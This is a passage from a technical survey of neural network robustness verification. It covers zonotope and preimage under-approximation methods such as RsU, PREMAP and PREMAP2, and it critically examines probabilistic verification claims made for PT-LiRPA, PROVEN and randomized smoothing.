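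The confidence level measures how much of the output region the search has covered, not the probability that the property holds. Random samples can easily miss a small unsafe region, as in the small network at ε = 0.35. If they do, and the hull contains all the sampled outputs, UR4NNV reports 100% confidence in a false property. A safe network can also get a low level because it has too many pieces to cover.

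This problem also appears in the published results. UR4NNV gave property φ₇ a confidence level of about 40% on a network where Marabou and exact star sets had both proved it false. It gave property φ₁ nearly 80% on another network. More runs didn't help much, because the levels stopped rising. Liang and colleagues call the level a preliminary reference and recommend UR4NNV mainly for falsification.

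### Zonotopes avoid the corner problem

Kopetzki and Günnemann had already under-approximated output sets with zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all the points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₙgₙ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are called generators. A box around an MNIST image needs only 784 generators, one per pixel.

The RsU algorithm propagates zonotopes through the weights exactly. At a ReLU layer, it takes each combination of signs that the neurons may have and looks for a large zonotope inside the part of the current one where they have those signs. It scales the generators by factors αᵢ between 0 and 1 and shifts the centre. A linear program maximises the sum of the factors while keeping the new zonotope inside that part. If there are too many zonotopes, RsU drops the smallest ones, which makes the under-approximation smaller but keeps it sound.

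One of their example zonotopes has centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5), so its second coordinate runs from −2.5 to 4.5. To under-approximate the part where this coordinate is positive, the linear program leaves two generators unchanged, shrinks (2, 3) to 58% of its length and moves the centre to about (6.83, 2.25). The new zonotope covers 29.3 of that part's 29.7 units of area. A fit this close is less likely in high dimensions, where a few scaling factors must satisfy constraints from many neurons.

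The final check is cheap. For a zonotope of outputs, the lowest difference between the scores of classes a and b is

c_a − c_b − Σᵢ |gᵢ,a − gᵢ,b|,

where gᵢ,a is the entry of gᵢ for class a. If a is the predicted class and this value is negative, the network is not robust.

Kopetzki and Günnemann compared their method, RsU, with gradient attacks. RsU found about as many non-robust inputs as PGD when every input value could change by the same amount, and slightly more when the limits differed between values. It did better than PGD when the values changed together, as when a whole picture becomes brighter. The networks were very small, with at most five hidden layers of 30 neurons in the classification tests, and the images had been reduced from 784 values to 30, so the results don't show how RsU would perform on full-size images.

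Another option is to describe all the pieces together. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) does this with zonotopes in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1. This avoids listing every piece, but checking a property still requires a search over the values of those coefficients.

### Guaranteed ranges for smooth networks

For networks with smooth activations, such as sigmoid and tanh, bounds on the slope can guarantee that the output reaches certain values. Let v be the output at the centre of the input box and rᵢ the distance that input i can move in either direction. Let mᵢ and Mᵢ be the smallest and largest absolute slopes of the output with respect to input i anywhere in the box. Then the output's true range contains

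[v − Σ mᵢrᵢ, v + Σ mᵢrᵢ]

and lies inside

[v − Σ Mᵢrᵢ, v + Σ Mᵢrᵢ].

If mᵢ is positive, the slope never changes sign, so moving input i to one end of its range raises the output by at least mᵢrᵢ, and moving it to the other end lowers the output by at least mᵢrᵢ. The output is continuous, so it also takes every value in between. An input whose slope may be zero adds nothing to the inner range.

The two-sigmoid network from the previous section has the margin 0.5 − σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The margin is 0.5 at the centre. Bounding the two sigmoids separately gives an absolute slope between 0 and 0.145 for x₁ and between 0.21 and 0.5 for x₂. The inner range is therefore [0.29, 0.71] and the outer range is [−0.145, 1.145]. The true range, about [0.04, 0.96], lies between them. The gap is too wide to determine whether the network is robust, because the outer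 range includes negative margins and the inner range doesn't.

*RINO* (Goubault and Putot, 2022) applied this method to physical systems controlled by a neural network. If the verifier knows v only to within an interval, the inner range shrinks by the width of that interval and may disappear. The range often disappeared in the paper's benchmarks. Across 14 runs with a time step of 0.05 (1 for a model car on a hill), the tool found a non-empty inner range for only 15 of 40 state variables. Three of these 15 belong to a cruise-control model and follow equations that don't involve the network.

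When an inner range exists, it can prove a violation. In one benchmark, Goubault and Putot required a variable to stay below 1. The over-approximation extended beyond 1, which showed only that a violation was possible. The inner range also extended beyond 1, which proved that the violation was real. The analysis took less than a second. Simulated trajectories covered almost the same range as the over-approximation, so simulation would probably have revealed the violation too, but ordinary simulation doesn't bound its numerical errors.

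RINO was about 9 to 500 times as fast as two other tools that compute only over-approximations. It can also compute the values that a system can reach regardless of any outside disturbance. It doesn't handle ReLU, and Goubault and Putot expect the method to be less natural for ReLU networks. A ReLU's slope is zero whenever the neuron is inactive, which tends to make mᵢ zero.

### Was UR4NNV the first?

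Liang and colleagues say that UR4NNV is, as far as they know, the first use of under-approximation in neural network verification. This is wrong, because a 2020 paper by Kopetzki and Günnemann had already under-approximated the output sets of ReLU networks to prove that the networks were not robust. Goubault and Putot claim only the first inner approximations for systems with neural controllers. The 2020 paper doesn't contradict that claim, because it covers networks on their own.

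The general idea is older than either. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021), also by Goubault and Putot, cites interval methods from 2010 for under-approximating the image of a nonlinear function. UR4NNV seems to add the random choice of one branch per run, with a fixed number of vertices.

Some work from 2026 under-approximates sets of inputs instead. *BernBRS* (2026) splits the inputs of a network with polynomial activations into regions, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) works backwards from the states that a controlled system should reach. Both certify that every input in their under-approximated sets leads to the target.

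## Can robustness be proved for part of the input region?

Yes. A perturbation region that contains counterexamples can also contain large areas where the network is certainly right. In the small ReLU network at ε = 2, take the strip where x₁ lies between −2 and −1.5. There p₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ is never positive, so a₁ = 0, and p₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂ is at least 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. Hence q₁ is negative, b₁ = 0, and the margin is simply

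f = −3x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 0.5.

Every input in the strip is safe, and the strip makes up 12.5% of the region. In total, inputs with a positive margin make up about 60% of the region.

This set of safe inputs is a preimage, and the strip is an under-approximation of it. Unlike the output polytopes of the previous section, the strip proves that the network is correct on every input it contains, but it cannot prove that the network is wrong anywhere, because inputs outside the strip may also be safe.

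Computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, as *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so practical methods approximate the preimage instead.

### From a lower bound to a safe polytope

Linear relaxation gives a linear function L that lies below the margin everywhere on a box. A robustness verifier computes the lowest value of L on the box and returns no proof if that value is negative. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, instead find the inputs where L is positive. The margin is also positive at those inputs, so an over-approximation of the network yields an under-approximation of the safe inputs. With several wrong classes, there is one such function for each, and the inputs where all of them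 are positive form a polytope.

The best relaxation for this purpose can be a poor one for ordinary verification. In the first section, slope 0 was the better choice for the lower line of the neuron a₂, but the resulting bound is negative on the whole box and proves no input safe. Slope 1 gives

L = −10x₁ + 10.125x₂ − 35.88,

which has a worse minimum but is positive in a triangle at the corner (−2, 3). The triangle covers 6.5% of the box.

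Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the slopes to maximise the polytope's volume, which they estimate by drawing random inputs and counting those where L is positive. This count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they replace the test of whether L is positive with a sigmoid of L and adjust the slopes by gradient steps. As in α-CROWN, a bad choice of slope only weakens the result, here by making the polytope smaller.

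(They require L ≥ 0, which counts ties as correct. On the small network this would add the plateau of zero margin, 5.7% of the box, to the safe set.)

### Splitting the region

One polytope rarely covers much of the preimage, so the algorithm refines it:

1. Compute a polytope for the whole region.
2. Pick the piece with the largest volume of safe but unproved inputs, as estimated from samples.
3. Split that piece in two, either by halving the interval of one input or by the sign of one ReLU's pre-activation value.
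4. Compute and optimise new bounds on both halves, and replace the old polytope with the two new ones.
5. Repeat until the polytopes reach a target volume or the iterations run out.

The result is a union of polytopes that don't overlap. The user can stop the algorithm at any time and keep what it has proved so far.

On the small network, halving the box at x₁ = 0 narrows the neurons' intervals in both halves. In the left half p₁ now lies in [−5, 3] and p₂ in [−4, 18], so q₁ lies in [−36, 12] and b₁ stays below 0.25q₁ + 9. The terms in a₁ cancel, leaving

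f ≥ 2a₂ − 18 ≥ −6x₁ + 8x₂ − 18,

which is positive on 18.8% of the original box. The right half adds a sliver of 0.3%. Halving at x₂ = 1 instead would have given only 9.3% in total. Zhang and colleagues find the better cut by trying every input, whereas the usual rule of cutting the longest edge can't separate two edges of equal length. On five benchmark networks their rule needed 42% fewer polytopes on average than the longest-edge rule, though trying every cut made it slower overall.

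The left half still contains safe but unproved inputs covering 27% of the box, compared with 14% for the right half, so the algorithm cuts the left half next. This time x₂ = 1 is the better place to cut.

| Splits | Share of the box proved safe |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| x₁ = 0 | 19.1% |
| x₁ = 0, then x₂ = 1 in the left half | 34.4% |
| Sign of p₁ only | 35.3% |
| Signs of p₁, p₂ and q₁ | 60.4% (all safe inputs) |

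A ReLU split is more effective here because it removes a neuron's relaxation error entirely. Where p₁ is negative, a₁ = 0 and the margin is a₂, so one polytope covers every safe input on that side. Splitting on p₂ and q₁ where they still matter makes the network linear on each piece, and three polytopes then describe the safe set exactly.

### When the boundary of a split is bent

Zhang and colleagues choose the ReLU that divides the volume most evenly. On the small network that would be q₁, with 46% and 54% of the volume on its two sides. But q₁ depends on neurons that may switch on or off, so the line q₁ = 0 has a kink and can't serve as the side of a polytope. A linear bound on q₁ has to replace it.

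Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that in *PREMAP*, an extended version of the method, any linear function between the neuron's lower and upper bounds can serve as the border. This keeps the polytopes from overlapping, but taken literally it isn't sound. At (0.8, 1), the true value of q₁ is 7.2, but one valid linear lower bound on q₁ gives −4.5. Using that bound as the border puts the point on the inactive side, where the verifier sets b₁ = 0 and computes f ≥ 1.6, although the actual margin is −7.6. To be sound, the inactive side must use the upper bound on q₁ and the active side must use the lower bound, which leaves the inputs between the two borders unproved.

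*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version, PREMAP2, which defines each piece by the neuron's true sign. The pieces are therefore valid, but they may have bent sides, in which case they are not polytopes.

The PREMAP paper also uses each split to tighten the bounds. On the side where a neuron's value z is negative or zero, adding βz to a lower bound L gives another valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0. If z is known exactly, this only lowers the bound. When z depends on earlier neurons that the verifier has relaxed, however, adding βz changes those neurons' weights in the bound, which can reduce the relaxation error by more than the term itself lowers the bound. For one MNIST task, Zhang and colleagues report average gains in precision of up to 58.6% from optimising β.

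### Coverage and running times

The papers report coverage, which is the volume of the polytopes divided by the volume of the true preimage. Coverage of 100% on the small network would mean that 60% of the box is proved safe. For the first two splits in the table above, coverage is 32% and 57%.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an exact method from 2020 on networks of about 20 hidden neurons. For a network that assigns positions to one of four parking lots, the exact method took around 50 minutes to compute the preimage of one lot, which is the set of positions assigned to it. Their method took 1.2 seconds for the first lot and covered 95.7% of the preimage. On nine collision-avoidance networks with four inputs, the exact method averaged 6,363 seconds and 131 polytopes. The new method averaged 11 seconds, 12 polytopes and 91% coverage.

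For images they used ReLU splitting, on an MNIST network with layers of 100 neurons. When every pixel could change by up to 0.05, they covered the whole preimage in 3 seconds, according to sampling estimates. At 0.07, covering 75% took 247 polytopes and two minutes, and at 0.08 it took 522 polytopes and five minutes. At 0.09 the algorithm stopped after eight minutes with 16.5% covered. Going from 0.05 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of a 784-dimensional box by about 10¹¹⁵, so the running time clearly doesn't grow in proportion to the volume.

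Verification can be harder even when fewer pixels change. When the pixels in a 4 × 4 patch at the centre of the image could change arbitrarily, the method had covered only 38% of the input region after 456 seconds. For a 6 × 6 patch in the corner, it covered the whole region in 9 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suspect that changing central pixels leaves more ReLUs undecided.

### Inputs or neurons: how cost grows

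Halving every input once produces 2ᵈ boxes for d inputs. That is 4 boxes for the parking network and 256 for a controller with eight inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image, which is as many as the region has corners and far too many to check. With ReLU splitting, the number of pieces depends instead on the number of undecided neurons. It can also grow exponentially, but it often stays manageable when the input region is small.

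For controllers with few inputs, neither kind of split is always better. The table shows the coverage that three versions reached on networks that balance a pole on a cart (Cartpole, four inputs), land a spacecraft (Lunarlander, eight) and steer an aircraft back to its leader (Dubinsrejoin, eight). Each run with ReLU splitting had a ten-minute limit.

| Task | Input splitting, 2023 | ReLU splitting, PREMAP | ReLU splitting, PREMAP2 |
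|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 76.5% in 27 s | 26.6% in 600 s | 77.6% in 21 s |
| Lunarlander | 75.0% in 135 s | 48.8% in 600 s | 75.0% in 30 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 75.8% in 35 s | 0% in 600 s | 46.5% in 596 s |

Björklund and colleagues report a speed-up of at least an order of magnitude on such tasks, but they compare the two right-hand columns. They acknowledge that input splitting may suit some of the tasks better. Against the older input-splitting runs, PREMAP2 is about 4.5 times as fast on Lunarlander, slightly faster on Cartpole and much worse on Dubinsrejoin. (The older runs may also have used a graphics processor, which the PREMAP2 runs did not.)

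PREMAP2's advantage is clearer on images. Björklund and colleagues placed patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels on photographs of traffic signs and counted how often each tool covered 90% of the preimage within ten minutes. They also tested ProbSpec, a tool by Boetius, Leue and Sutter that splits only inputs.

| Tool | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% |
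| PREMAP | 50% | 36% |
| ProbSpec | 29% | 13% |

Some of these cases need no split. Of the rest, PREMAP2 finished 79% and 68%, PREMAP 32% and 30%, and ProbSpec 4% and 5%. The convolutional network has fewer parameters but is harder because its first layer alone has 28,800 activations.

Most of the improvement comes from choosing better neurons to split. The balanced-volume rule does not account for how much a split will tighten the bounds, so PREMAP2 scores neurons by how loose their relaxation is. Björklund and colleagues also tried two scores that compare a neuron's computed interval with its sampled range, which underestimates its domain, but the final combination includes neither.

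All these tools guarantee that every region they return is safe. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents RF-ProVe, which has a weaker guarantee but can handle harder tasks. It builds regions with randomised decision trees and guarantees only that, with high probability, they are almost entirely safe.

### Where sampling enters the guarantee

Like DualApp, the 2023 method uses samples to make its choices but not to prove that a polytope is safe. With too few samples, the algorithm needs more polytopes. On Cartpole, the number of polytopes stopped falling noticeably at about 10,000 samples.

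Zhang and colleagues define a quantitative property, which holds if at least a proportion p of the region is safe. Their verifier first estimates the volume of the polytopes by sampling. If the estimate reaches p, it computes the exact volume and returns "true" only if that also reaches p. They used this method to prove that the parking network is right on at least 95% of one lot, which took two polytopes and 0.9 seconds. They also proved that a collision-avoidance network gives the correct advice on at least 90% of a chosen set of situations.

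Exact volumes require heavy computation, which is infeasible for images. The algorithm printed in the PREMAP paper omits this step and returns "true" based on the estimate alone. The paper calls the algorithm sound, but the proof needs an exact volume, so the printed algorithm's answer is only statistical.

PREMAP2 computes confidence intervals for its volume estimates by bootstrapping, which means redrawing from the existing samples many times and recording how much the estimate varies. With 2,000 samples, most of its 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide. But if every sample lies in a proved piece, every redraw gives 100% and the interval has zero width, even though a small unproved part may well remain.

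### Proving inputs unsafe

A linear function U that lies above the margin gives the opposite result. Wherever U is negative, the input is certainly a counterexample, so the rest of the box is an over-approximation of the safe inputs. On the small network one such function is

U = −21.6x₁ + 6.9x₂ + 32.1.

It is negative in a triangle at (2, −1) that covers 6.8% of the box. Without a split, the safe share therefore lies between 6.5% and 93.2%. The cut at x₁ = 0 narrows this range to 19.1–89.8%.

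In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) compute over-approximated preimages with INVPROP, which uses the condition on the output to narrow the intervals of hidden neurons. In one of their examples, the input x is between −2 and 2, and the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) must not exceed 1.02. The output condition alone limits each ReLU to 1.02, so x can be at most 1.02. The same condition gives x ≤ 0.01 when combined with the fact that the second neuron's input is always 1 more than the first's.

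An over-approximated preimage may include unsafe inputs, so it can't show that a given share of inputs is safe. But removing an over-approximation of the unsafe inputs from the input region leaves an under-approximation of the safe ones. Zhang and colleagues adapted INVPROP in this way for the parking network, where it covered 92.1% in 2.6 seconds, while their own method, PREMAP, covered 95.7% in 1.2 seconds. INVPROP did slightly better at over-approximation, where its set was 4.3% too large. PREMAP's was 9.2% too large and took a little longer to compute.

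### What a proved share is worth against an attacker

A proved share below 100% gives no protection against an attacker who can choose any input in the region. In high dimension, even a share that rounds to 100% may provide very little information. If L behaves like the linear margin with 784 inputs in the second section, L is negative on less than one part in 10⁴² of the box. The polytope then contains practically the whole region but excludes the corner that a gradient attack tries first.

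In the 2023 paper, when each MNIST pixel could change by 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while the preimage method reported 100% coverage in 3 seconds with two polytopes. This is probably because the verifier had to prove the whole region robust, while the preimage method only had to prove part of it and estimate that part's size by sampling. Zhang and colleagues note that the coverage figure is subject to sampling error. Even if all of 10,000 samples fall in the polytopes, the unproved part could be as large as 0.03% of the region. On the small network at ε = 0.35, all the counterexamples would fit into about that much.

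The proved share of the region is more informative when inputs are random than when an attacker chooses them. If sensor noise is spread evenly over the region, the share is a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer. For other kinds of noise, PREMAP2 can weight the samples, for instance to favour patches no brighter than the rest of the photograph. But this probability applies to a single input. If a controller is proved right on 95% of its states and meets a new random state at each of 100 steps, it is guaranteed only a 0.6% chance of being right at every step.

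For controllers, the polytopes may be more useful than their volume. On one Cartpole task, α,β-CROWN showed only that the property fails, while the preimage method returned two polytopes that cover 94.9% of the safe states. A program could test a few linear inequalities at each step and switch to a simpler controller whenever the state lies outside both polytopes. The same check can't protect an image classifier from an attacker, because the classifier receives only the altered image and the region is defined around the original.

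## What confidence can random samples give without a proof?

Random samples can show, with any confidence short of certainty, that counterexamples fill at most a small share of the perturbation region, but not that there are none. PT-LiRPA, a method that Marzari and colleagues published in December 2025, is meant to support the stronger conclusion by using sampled neuron ranges in a linear relaxation. Its published radii are much larger than those of worst-case verifiers, but its formulas don't appear to support the paper's claim of 99% confidence in them.

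### How many samples bound the unsafe share

Suppose counterexamples fill a share v of the region. A uniform random input misses them with probability 1 − v, so n independent inputs all miss them with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. If v is 1 − R or more, this probability is at most Rⁿ. When n samples all have a positive margin, one can therefore state with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that the unsafe share is below 1 − R. To reach confidence ψ, the test needs

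n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln R

samples. For R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, that is 4,603. The number depends on neither the size of the network nor the number of inputs, but a share ten times smaller takes about ten times as many samples.

The 99% confidence describes how reliable the test is, not the probability that a network that passes is robust. Among networks for which exactly 0.1% of inputs are unsafe, about one in a hundred would pass.

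In the small ReLU network at ε = 0.35, counterexamples make up about 1/3,000 of the region. The network passes a test of 4,603 random samples about 22% of the time, and the conclusion that less than 0.1% of the region is unsafe is then correct. But PGD with ten restarts finds a counterexample 64% of the time. The gap between sampling and gradient steps is far wider for the linear margin with 784 inputs in the second section.

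### Sampled ranges in a linear relaxation

PT-LiRPA changes one step of an ordinary verifier. It works as follows:

1. Run a PGD attack, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
2. Draw n uniform inputs from the region, run the network on them, and record the lowest and highest pre-activation value of each neuron.
3. Widen each recorded range by a correction for the values that the samples missed.
4. Use the result as the neuron's approximation domain in CROWN or a similar method.
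5. If the output bounds don't settle the question, split the problem and repeat the procedure on each part.

Unlike DualApp, PT-LiRPA doesn't check its lines on an over-estimated domain, so its result is not a full proof.

On the small network at ε = 2, the interval method puts q₁ in [−36, 28]. With 10,000 samples, Marzari and colleagues found [−35.96, 21.9]. The upper line for b₁ is then lower, and CROWN gives

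f ≥ −1.2x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 30.2,

which is at least −34.4 on the region, compared with −42 before. With the correction, the range of q₁ becomes [−36.21, 22.28] and the bound −34.9. The upper bound on f hardly changes. The true minimum is −33, so both lower bounds are valid here.

The exact neuron ranges give −34.55 in the same calculation, so the uncorrected bound of −34.4 is slightly higher than the relaxation can justify. An error of this size matters when the margin is close to zero. At ε = 0.342, just beyond the true robustness radius, the margin at the worst corner is −0.022, and the relaxation gives the same value with exact ranges and suitable slopes. With 10,000 samples, the upper end of q₁ is typically 2.09 instead of 2.16, and the lower end is −10.09 instead of −10.16. The bound then rises to about +0.08, and the verifier declares the network robust unless its PGD attack has already found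 the corner.

### Wilks limits for one neuron and for many

The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1942 how much of a population a sampled range is likely to contain. *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits* explains the one-sided case, in which at least a share R of the population lies above the smallest of n sampled values, again with confidence 1 − Rⁿ.

Marzari and colleagues use this formula for the whole interval between the smallest and the largest value. But an interval can miss inputs at both ends, and Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the tolerance intervals in Tolerance Intervals (Nonnormal Distribution)* accordingly gives two-sided limits a formula of their own. For the interval from the minimum to the maximum, the confidence is

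1 − Rⁿ − n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹.

With 4,603 samples and R = 0.999, this is 94.4%. Reaching 99% takes about 6,640 samples.

A network with m neurons needs all its ranges to hold together. Marzari and colleagues allow each neuron to fail on a share (1 − R)/m of the inputs and require, for each one,

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m).

For the four hidden neurons of the small network, with R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, this formula requires about 23,950 samples per neuron, or 32,800 in its two-sided version. The paper uses 10,000 and calls them sufficient. By its own formula, 10,000 samples give only 71% confidence for a share of 99.9%, but 99% confidence for a share of 99.76%.

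The number of samples required grows quickly with the size of the network. One network in the paper's experiments has 45,000 nodes and would need about 690 million samples per neuron. With the 350,000 used in the experiments, the formula gives an upper bound of 197% on the unsafe share, which is no guarantee because a share can never exceed 100%.

The published algorithm also draws one set of samples for all neurons, while the theorem assumes a separate set for each. This barely weakens the guarantee, because the neurons' failure probabilities can be added without assuming independence. For four neurons, the guaranteed confidence falls only from 99% to 98.996%.

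A larger problem is that even a valid Wilks guarantee would establish only that the linear bound holds on a share R of the region. Running the network on 4,603 random inputs and checking the margin supports the same claim about robustness directly, for a network of any size. Marzari and colleagues call this guarantee weak and add the correction to cover every input.

### Correcting for the values that samples miss

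The Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the neuron's value can change with the input, can be used to bound how much of the range the samples miss. If a sample lies within Δ/L of the point where the true minimum occurs, the sampled minimum is at most Δ too high. Marzari and colleagues use the volume of a ball to bound the probability of this, but their formula doesn't divide by the volume of the region or allow for a minimum in a corner. For the lower end of q₁ with Δ = 1 and 10,000 samples, the printed formula gives a failure probability of e⁻¹⁴⁸, while including both factors gives about 10%. In high dimensions the ball fills almost none of the region, and Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes too loose to use.

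PT-LiRPA's correction comes from extreme value theory, which studies how the largest and smallest of many random values behave. *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* gives conditions under which the smallest sampled value of a function, suitably scaled, follows the law 1 − exp(−cyᵃ). In 1981, Laurens de Haan studied uniform sampling of a function with a single minimum point. De Carvalho's *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics* presents such intervals as a neglected advantage of random search over deterministic algorithms.

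The derivation is short. Let l\* be the true minimum and Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … the sampled values in order. Suppose that the share of inputs with values within y of l\* is proportional to yᵃ when y is small. Given Y₂, the quantity ((Y₁ − l\*)/(Y₂ − l\*))ᵃ is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It is below 1 − p with probability 1 − p, which means that

Y₁ − l\* ≤ (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1).

PT-LiRPA subtracts a correction of this form from Y₁ and adds a similar one at the upper end. It estimates the exponent from the samples as

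a ≈ ln ν / ln((Y_ν − Y₃)/(Y₃ − Y₂)),

where ν is n^0.85 rounded down. The paper's correction has the exponent −a where the derivation gives −1/a, although its estimate of a is an estimate of the same power. If this is an error, the printed correction is too small by a factor of about a² when p is small.

The printed and derived formulas differ greatly even with two inputs. For a linear function on a square, a = 2 at the lowest corner, so with p = 0.01 the printed formula multiplies the gap Y₂ − Y₁ by about 49 and the derived one by about 199. For the lower end of p₁ at ε = 2, the gap between the two lowest of 10,000 values averages 0.035, so even the printed correction would average 1.7. The correction in the paper's example is 0.06. The example doesn't state p, but such small corrections imply a confidence much lower than 99%. Two of the corrected ranges still end below the true maximum,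 at 6.99 instead of 7 for p₁ and at 19.92 instead of 20 for q₂.

Larger corrections would remove most of the benefit. At ε = 0.3, the small network is robust, and exact ranges prove this with a bound of 1.7. With average gaps, the printed correction at p = 0.01 lowers the bound to about −0.4, so the proof fails.

Marzari and colleagues add that the theory needs a differentiable function, so for ReLU networks they split the region by the state of each undecided ReLU and discard samples on the wrong side. They report discarding under 5% of samples on average. It is unclear how this figure can hold for all the pieces, because the two sides of a split together contain every sample. The split may also be unnecessary, since a piecewise linear function with a single lowest point follows a power law near that point.

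### Reported gains over other methods

Marzari and colleagues compared the average radius that four methods certified on ten images per network. Two of these methods, PROVEN and randomized smoothing, are also probabilistic.

PROVEN, by Lily Weng, Pin-Yu Chen and others, keeps the sound linear bounds of a verifier like CROWN but considers random inputs instead of the worst one. Suppose that the linear function L(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + c lies below the margin everywhere in the region, and that L(x₀) is positive. If the coordinates vary independently within ε of x₀ and average to x₀, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the share of unsafe inputs by

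exp(−L(x₀)² / (2ε² Σ wᵢ²)).

With 784 equal weights of size w, a worst-case proof requires L(x₀) to exceed 784εw, while 85εw is enough to keep the unsafe share below 1%. The gains in practice are much smaller, probably because L must still be a valid bound on the whole box and gets looser as the box grows.

Randomized smoothing, as formulated by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019, replaces the network's prediction with a majority vote among its predictions on noisy copies of the input. Samples estimate the size of the majority, and a theorem converts this estimate into a radius within which no change to the input, even one chosen by an adversary, alters the vote. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original network.

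| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1024, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA's radius was up to 3.62 times CROWN's, 3.31 times PROVEN's and 2.26 times that of smoothing. However, it was only 0.4% larger than PROVEN's on the first network and smaller than that of smoothing on the last. PT-LiRPA's radii were 1.4 to 1.86 times those of newer worst-case methods, including α-CROWN. Marzari and colleagues took the PROVEN figures from the PROVEN paper because they could not obtain working code.

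The three probabilistic methods all have a stated guarantee of at least 99%, but the percentage measures something different for each. For PROVEN, it is the share of random inputs that the network classifies correctly. For smoothing, it is the confidence in the estimated vote, and for PT-LiRPA, it is the confidence that all the neuron ranges are right. A larger radius in the table is therefore not always a better result.

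Marzari and colleagues also added their method to α,β-CROWN and ran it on four benchmarks from the annual verification competition:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | Undecided, before and after | Time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property φ₃ | 5 | 45 | 0, 0 | 26 s, 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 32 | 0, 0 | 90 s, 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, bias field | 16 | 72 | 2, 0 | 1,554 s, 409 s |
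| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 24 | 6, 0 | 1,430 s, 426 s |

A bias field is a smooth change of brightness across the image, here controlled by 16 parameters. PT-LiRPA declared all eight previously undecided instances robust. Some of them may be, but the comparison doesn't prove that any of them are. On the other instances, the two versions returned the same numbers of robust and non-robust answers, which is some evidence that PT-LiRPA rarely errs on these benchmarks.

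The paper calls the sampling time negligible, at about a millisecond for each set of 350,000 samples on the smallest network. This can't be the full time, because the first layer alone needs about 280 billion multiplications, which would take the graphics card about 15 milliseconds at its peak single-precision speed. The timer may have stopped before the card finished. The total times, which are more informative, were 1.3 to 3.5 times CROWN's.

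### Which confidence the experiments support

Each end of each range fails with probability p. Adding these probabilities shows that the ranges of m neurons all hold with probability at least 1 − 2mp. At p = 0.01, this lower bound reaches zero at 50 neurons. The MNIST networks have at least 1,024 neurons, so an overall confidence of 99% requires p ≈ 0.000005. The bias-field network requires p ≈ 0.0000001 for the same confidence.

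The experiments that measure the size of the correction use p = 0.01, and the paper describes their results as 99% confident. For the comparison of radii and the competition experiments, the paper claims an overall confidence of 1 − 2mp ≥ 0.99. That claim is hard to reconcile with another of its experiments, on the MNIST 2 × 1024 network, where PT-LiRPA's output bounds became looser than α-CROWN's once 1 − p rose above 0.995. An overall confidence of 99% needs 1 − p ≈ 0.999995, where the correction is about a thousand times as large as at 0.995. Yet the paper reports a radius 1.6 times α-CROWN's on the same network. Most likely, p was 0.01 or similar throughout, in which case the formula gives no overall confidence.

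Repeated tests weaken the guarantee further, because the stated confidence applies to only one set of sampled ranges. Branch and bound samples a new set for every part of a split problem, and each set can fail. The search for the largest radius on the MNIST 2 × 1024 network computed ranges 253 times for ten images, or about 25 times per image.

The output bounds may still be right when many of the neuron ranges are wrong. For one MNIST image, Marzari and colleagues computed the exact output ranges with a complete solver, and PT-LiRPA's bounds enclosed all ten, even at 1 − p = 0.8. A relaxation usually has some slack, and the worst input for the whole network rarely pushes many neurons to the ends of their ranges. Both facts suggest that errors will be few in practice, but the theorem doesn't quantify their effect.

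### Why the tail is out of reach in high dimension

Sampling estimates a share or an average equally well in any dimension, but it is much worse at finding extremes. *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?* (Polyak and Shcherbakov, 2016) shows this for linear functions on a box. If the function depends on a single coordinate, the best of 59 samples is within 10% of the maximum with probability 95%, however many other coordinates there are. If the function is the sum of ten coordinates, the same accuracy takes about 11 billion samples. Getting within 5% takes 12 million samples for a sum of five coordinates and 11 trillion for a sum of ten.

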